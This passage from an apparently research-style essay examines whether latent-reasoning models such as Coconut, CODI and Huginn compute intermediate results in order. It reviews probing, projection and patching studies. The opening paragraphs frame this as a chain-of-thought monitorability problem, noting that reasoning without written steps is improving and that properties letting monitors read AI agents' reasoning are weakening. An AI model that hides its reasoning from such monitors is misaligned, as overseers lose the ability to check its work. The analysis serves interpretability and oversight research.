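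Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models also reason better without written steps when better pretraining makes their base model better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. This kind of reasoning should therefore keep improving even if no developer sets out to train it.

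Developers often oversee AI agents by having another model read what the agents write. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

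Reading hidden states could fill part of the gap, but the evidence that it works comes from much easier problems. Adding two atomic numbers takes three steps, counting the lookups, and the equations take four. A problem that takes a good student 40 minutes may require dozens of steps, and some of its intermediate results may be ideas or partial arguments that no single token can express. Even with just 20 results, all of them numbers, a search that found each one 95% of the time would find all 20 in only 36% of cases if the misses were independent.

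Outside researchers can't try this on Astra because every search described here needs the model's hidden states. Researchers could study DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 because the developers had released the weights. For closed models, only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can test whether projection still recovers anything from the harder problems.

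## Whether models work through the reference steps in order

A full set of intermediate results doesn't show how a model got them. In Carmen's problem, Coconut may have computed 30, then 40, and then added them, or it may have computed both products at once. It may also have reached 70 by a quicker route that still produced 30 and 40 in its hidden states.

The backtracking search requires operands to appear at earlier positions than the result they feed, but this is a weak test of order when the search doesn't have to find the question's numbers in the hidden states. A two-step solution then has only one intermediate result, so there is no order to check, and a match at any latent position counts. Solutions of one or two steps make up 49% of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 and 45% of CODI's. Carmen's solution has three steps, but neither product feeds the other, so the search accepts them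 in either order.

A longer chain of results is a stronger test of order because it is less likely to appear in order by chance. If m results each feed the next, and each appears at one random position of its own, they fall in the right order with probability 1/m!, which is 1/2 for two results and 1/6 for three. But many results appear at several positions, and the search has to find only one that fits. In the problem about Ali's medals, the reference solution adds 17 to reach 39. CODI's projections show 39 both before and after 17, so a backtracking search could accept the reference order. The earlier 39 suggests a different order, but it wouldn't affect the count.

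### Chains with only one route

Liang and Pan removed the choice of method with their chains of multiplications, which keep only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 4 and 3, the first step gives 7 × 4 + 1 = 29. The second gives 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, which leaves a remainder of 38.

On two-step chains, the intermediate result (29 here) appears in a three-layer CODI model's projections at all six latent positions, with an average probability that ranges from 36% to 71%. Probes find the last input, 3, only after the latent positions end, and several attention heads at the answer position attend directly to it in the question. So the model carries 29 through the latent tokens and does the last multiplication when it answers.

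Liang and Pan then took pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate results and copied one hidden state at a time from one problem to the other. Copying the state at the marker that opens the latent stretch produced the answer to the problem it came from 90% of the time. The rate was 80% at the first latent token, 72% at the second and 0.5% at the fifth, although 29 can still be read from the fifth. The answer position can read the number from several tokens, so changing a late copy leaves the earlier ones intact. When the researchers let the answer position read only one latent token, the model kept 97% of its correct answers with the second token and 28% with the sixth. A search that matched the 29 at the sixth position would find the right value, but that position tells us little about when the model computed it.

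In most training runs, the first of a three-step chain's two intermediate results is readable early in the latent tokens and the second near their end, which is good evidence of step-by-step work. On longer chains, probes don't recover the early results from either the latent tokens or the question's own positions, but the last two intermediate results still appear in order when both are readable. In a five-step chain, for example, the third of the four intermediate results appears in the early latent tokens and the fourth in the late ones.

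On chains of 31 steps, Liang and Pan varied the number of latent tokens from 1 to 20, and the model still tracked only the last one or two results, so a shortage of tokens is unlikely to be the reason. Their explanation, that some steps make earlier results irrelevant, applies to more inputs than 25. Multiplying by an input x sends d different totals to the same result, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and 50. The multiplication loses no information only when d = 1, which is true of 20 of the 49 possible inputs.

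To test this, the researchers replaced 50 with primes such as 41, for which no step loses information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result disappeared from the latent tokens. A second task showed the same difference, using lookup tables instead of arithmetic so that the researchers could choose what share of steps lost information. These models seem to manage long chains only when they don't need most of the history, at least with the amount of training they had.

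### When the values appear in written reasoning

A model that writes its steps shows what ordered work looks like from the inside. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?" and trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position. They then looked for the first position at which a probe was right more than 90% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

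| Value | Best probe accuracy before writing begins | Equation in which a probe first passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| C = 3 | 51% | "C = 3" |
| B = 5 | 23% | "B = 5" |
| A = 6 | 18% | "A = 6" |

Each value becomes readable shortly before the model writes it. On a two-step version of the task, nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters all showed this pattern.

The 51% for C may mean that the model begins some sums while it reads, or that the probe estimates a sum from its two operands. Kudo and colleagues kept the sums in the training and test sets separate, so the probe couldn't have memorised the test sums, but it could still have done rough addition. In another version, the question included a sum that the answer didn't need. Before the model began writing, probes recovered the result of this sum 44% of the time, compared with 48% for a sum that the answer did need. During the written steps,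 the recovery rate rose to 100% for the needed result and fell to 24% for the other.

Activation patching showed the same dependence on the written steps. Replacing hidden states over the question had little effect on the final answer, while replacing those over the latest relevant equation often changed it. The model therefore computes as it writes, mostly from what it has just written. But the prompt's worked examples fixed the order of the steps, so the experiment doesn't show which order the model would use without them.

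### Storing and computing in turn

In 2025, Sayam Goyal, Brad Peters and colleagues proposed that CODI alternates between latent tokens that store numbers and latent tokens that compute with them. Terry's yogurt problem fits this pattern, with results at the odd positions and symbols in between.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* looked for the same alternating pattern in other models built on GPT-2. Coconut alternates too, but with a different strength and timing, so a rule about which positions store results in CODI wouldn't apply to it. In Carmen's problem, for instance, Coconut has operands at positions 1 and 4 and results at 2 and 5. A model that had learned only to write its steps also alternated when the researchers gave it latent positions, so CODI's training can't explain the pattern. A position that projects to symbols may be computing something, but the symbols alone don't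 show that.

The same paper tested order by checking whether each latent token matches the reference step with the same number. The match rate fell steeply with depth in every model, and the researchers conclude that the latent tokens aren't an ordered scratchpad. This test is too strict for a model that spends two positions on each step, as Coconut on GPT-2 learns to do in training. Its second result would belong at the third or fourth position, so it would fail the test even if it worked through the steps in order. A fairer test would check whether the second result first appears at a later position than the first result does.

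If CODI stores results only at every other position, at most four of its seven positions can hold them. A five-step chain in which each result feeds the next needs all four, which might be part of why counts fall on longer solutions.

### Many paths at once

Hao and colleagues used the ProsQA logic puzzles to argue that Coconut explores several paths in parallel. They switched the model back to text after one or two latent tokens and measured how likely it was to name each category at that distance from the start. After one token, the probability was spread over several categories, and after two, more of it fell on those that lead to the answer. They interpreted this as breadth-first search.

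Such a search is possible in theory. A single vector can hold a weighted mix of the embeddings of every node reached so far, and another pass through the model can add their neighbours. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a two-layer transformer can use this method to tell whether one node of a graph leads to another. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training a pretrained model will produce them.

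Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that Coconut usually doesn't work through the reference steps in order. They projected its hidden states at each latent position and compared the probabilities of the correct next category, its wrong neighbours and the final answer. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer had the highest probability even before the first latent token. In the version that writes out its steps, the correct next category had the highest probability until the last step. The Coconut model seems to find the answer in a single pass and copy it forward through the latent positions, which agrees with the early-stopping results on logic puzzles.

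Small models without pretraining behaved differently on a simplified version of the task:

| Model | Accuracy with latent tokens | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2, 12 layers | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained from scratch, 2 layers | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Trained from scratch, 12 layers | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The models trained from scratch need their latent tokens, and those tokens put most of their probability on the correct next category but a good deal on its wrong neighbours. Width also matters more than depth. With about 15 million parameters, a model with 2 wide layers scored 96%, and one with 12 narrow layers scored 72%. The advantage of width would make sense if one vector has to hold many candidates.

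Still, a model that is only uncertain about which neighbour is correct would spread its probability in the same way. We should expect some uncertainty, since these models learned to predict the next node after each latent token. In a real parallel search, the next latent token should also encode the nodes that follow the wrong neighbours.

Pretraining may explain the difference. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several token embeddings. Its output stayed spread over many tokens until the last layers, then narrowed sharply. This effect grew during pretraining and was absent with random weights. The backtracking search reads the last layer, where a pretrained model may already have discarded most of the alternatives.

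The pattern Hao and colleagues saw also doesn't depend on feeding hidden states back. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reproduced it with learned tokens in place of the feedback. Mixing the training stages reversed the pattern, even with the feedback still in place.

The evidence discussed so far comes from logic puzzles. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* tested arithmetic. It used a Coconut model whose later training stages also included examples from earlier stages, which taught the model to continue in writing after any number of latent steps. The researchers let it take one to five latent steps, then sampled 100 written continuations. For comparison, they had another model write the same number of steps, always choosing the most likely token, and then sampled its continuations.

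| Steps before sampling | Different next steps (latent / written) | Correct answer at least once in 100 (latent / written) | Correct by majority vote (latent / written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 / 3.7 | 82% / 62% | 44% / 44% |
| 3 | 20.0 / 2.7 | 76% / 48% | 40% / 43% |
| 5 | 15.8 / 1.3 | 69% / 44% | 39% / 44% |

Latent steps leave many more continuations open, but the number doesn't keep growing as it would in a full breadth-first search, so the paper concludes that the model drops candidates along the way. The extra candidates don't improve the majority vote.

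Twenty different continuations aren't necessarily twenty different solutions, though. Coconut's list for Carmen's 40 also contains 44, 35 and 50, which are more likely imprecise versions of the same product than steps in other solutions. Sampling would count each as a separate possibility. When *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* counted only values from the reference solution, few latent tokens on arithmetic problems held two or more of them. The models therefore probably don't usually compute several reference steps in the same token, but they could still be searching through other solutions in parallel.

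Ordinary models can also represent options they don't output. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much information different parts of a model's computation share. On tasks with several correct continuations, the states before the output also carried information about correct ones the model didn't produce. So hidden states may carry some information about a second valid solution even if the model never works through it.

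### Committing to an answer and then switching

A model may also consider candidate answers one after another. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tested Huginn, which repeats a block of layers, on 260 four-option questions. They decoded the model's most probable option after each of 30 passes through the block. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first spread its probability over the options, then settled on "fish", and later changed to "echinoderm".

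Cui and Ye counted a switch when one option led for at least three passes in a row, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but all the abandoned options in their breakdown are wrong answers, so 33% is a fairer baseline. The new answer was correct in 52% of switches.

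The model was 34% more accurate in cases with a switch than in cases without one. This is probably a relative difference, roughly 52% against 39%, because a 34-point gap would put accuracy in the cases without a switch below random guessing. Cui and Ye conclude that the model does better because it revises its answer. However, the two groups contain different questions, and nobody tested whether preventing a switch lowers accuracy.

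The experiment tracks competing answers, not intermediate results, so it is compatible with Lu and colleagues' failure to find a stage in which Huginn held the intermediate result but not yet the answer. If a model did switch between solutions to a word problem, its hidden states could contain numbers from both, and researchers could tell which solution it had abandoned only from when those numbers appeared.

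### Order across layers

The models that compute over filler tokens have a different kind of order. Brauer and colleagues compared three ways for DeepSeek V3 to solve systems of equations, with 500 examples of each. Take the chain that runs from 50 through 100, 79 and 158 to 129:

- With no filler, the values appear at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones.
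- With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the dots.
- With written steps, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

The steps appear in order across positions only when the model writes out its reasoning. One reason is that the dots are known in advance, so the model processes them all in one pass, without having to finish the last layer at one dot before starting the next. In Coconut and CODI, the model has to compute latent tokens one at a time, because each is made from the last hidden state at the previous position.

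Two-fact addition also shows some order by position. The first fact is clearest in the first few dots, the second in later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. The sum has to come after the facts, but the model could look up the two facts in either order, so it may just be following the order in which the question names them.

A search could take layers into account. In a single pass, information can move only to higher layers and to the same or later positions. An operand at layer ℓ and position p can therefore feed a result at layer ℓ′ and position p′ only if

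ℓ < ℓ′ and p ≤ p′

In a model that feeds its hidden states back, an operand at an earlier latent position can feed a result at any layer of a later one, so the rule by position suits such models. For filler tokens, the rule wrongly rejects an operand and a result at the same dot in different layers, and wrongly accepts an operand that appears in a higher layer than the result it should feed. Even with these errors corrected, the rule could reject a genuine solution, because a hidden state may hold a value several layers before a projection can show it.

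### What each way of working would do to the search

The table shows what the backtracking search would return for a long chain, assuming the model answers correctly and numbers from the question count as already available.

| How the model works | What the search would find | What a success could show |
|---|---|---|
| One step after another | The whole chain, if every result stays readable | The model could have followed this order |
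| Early steps compressed, late steps in order | The last one or two results, then a failure | Nothing, because the count is zero |
| Several solutions at once | The reference, if it is one of them | The reference was a candidate |
| Answer first, with the steps as a by-product | The whole chain, if the results also appear in a suitable order | The results were present |
| Steps ordered by layer | Often a failure, since the last layer may show only the later values | Little about order without the lower layers |

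The search can therefore succeed even if the model did not work step by step, and it can fail when the model did most of the work that way. The strict setting, which requires every operand, would fail even on Liang and Pan's two-step chains, because the last input never appears in the latent tokens. The same direct route from the question to the answer could be one reason the strict search finds so few complete solutions in CODI.

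Dilgren and Wiegreffe's procedure could provide better evidence if researchers also ran it with the order reversed, so that each result has to appear before the operands used to compute it. A model that works in order should pass the normal search much more often than the reversed one. If both searches succeed equally often, the order rule contributes nothing to the count. The comparison needs solutions in which at least one intermediate result is used to compute another, which excludes all two-step problems and three-step ones like Carmen's.
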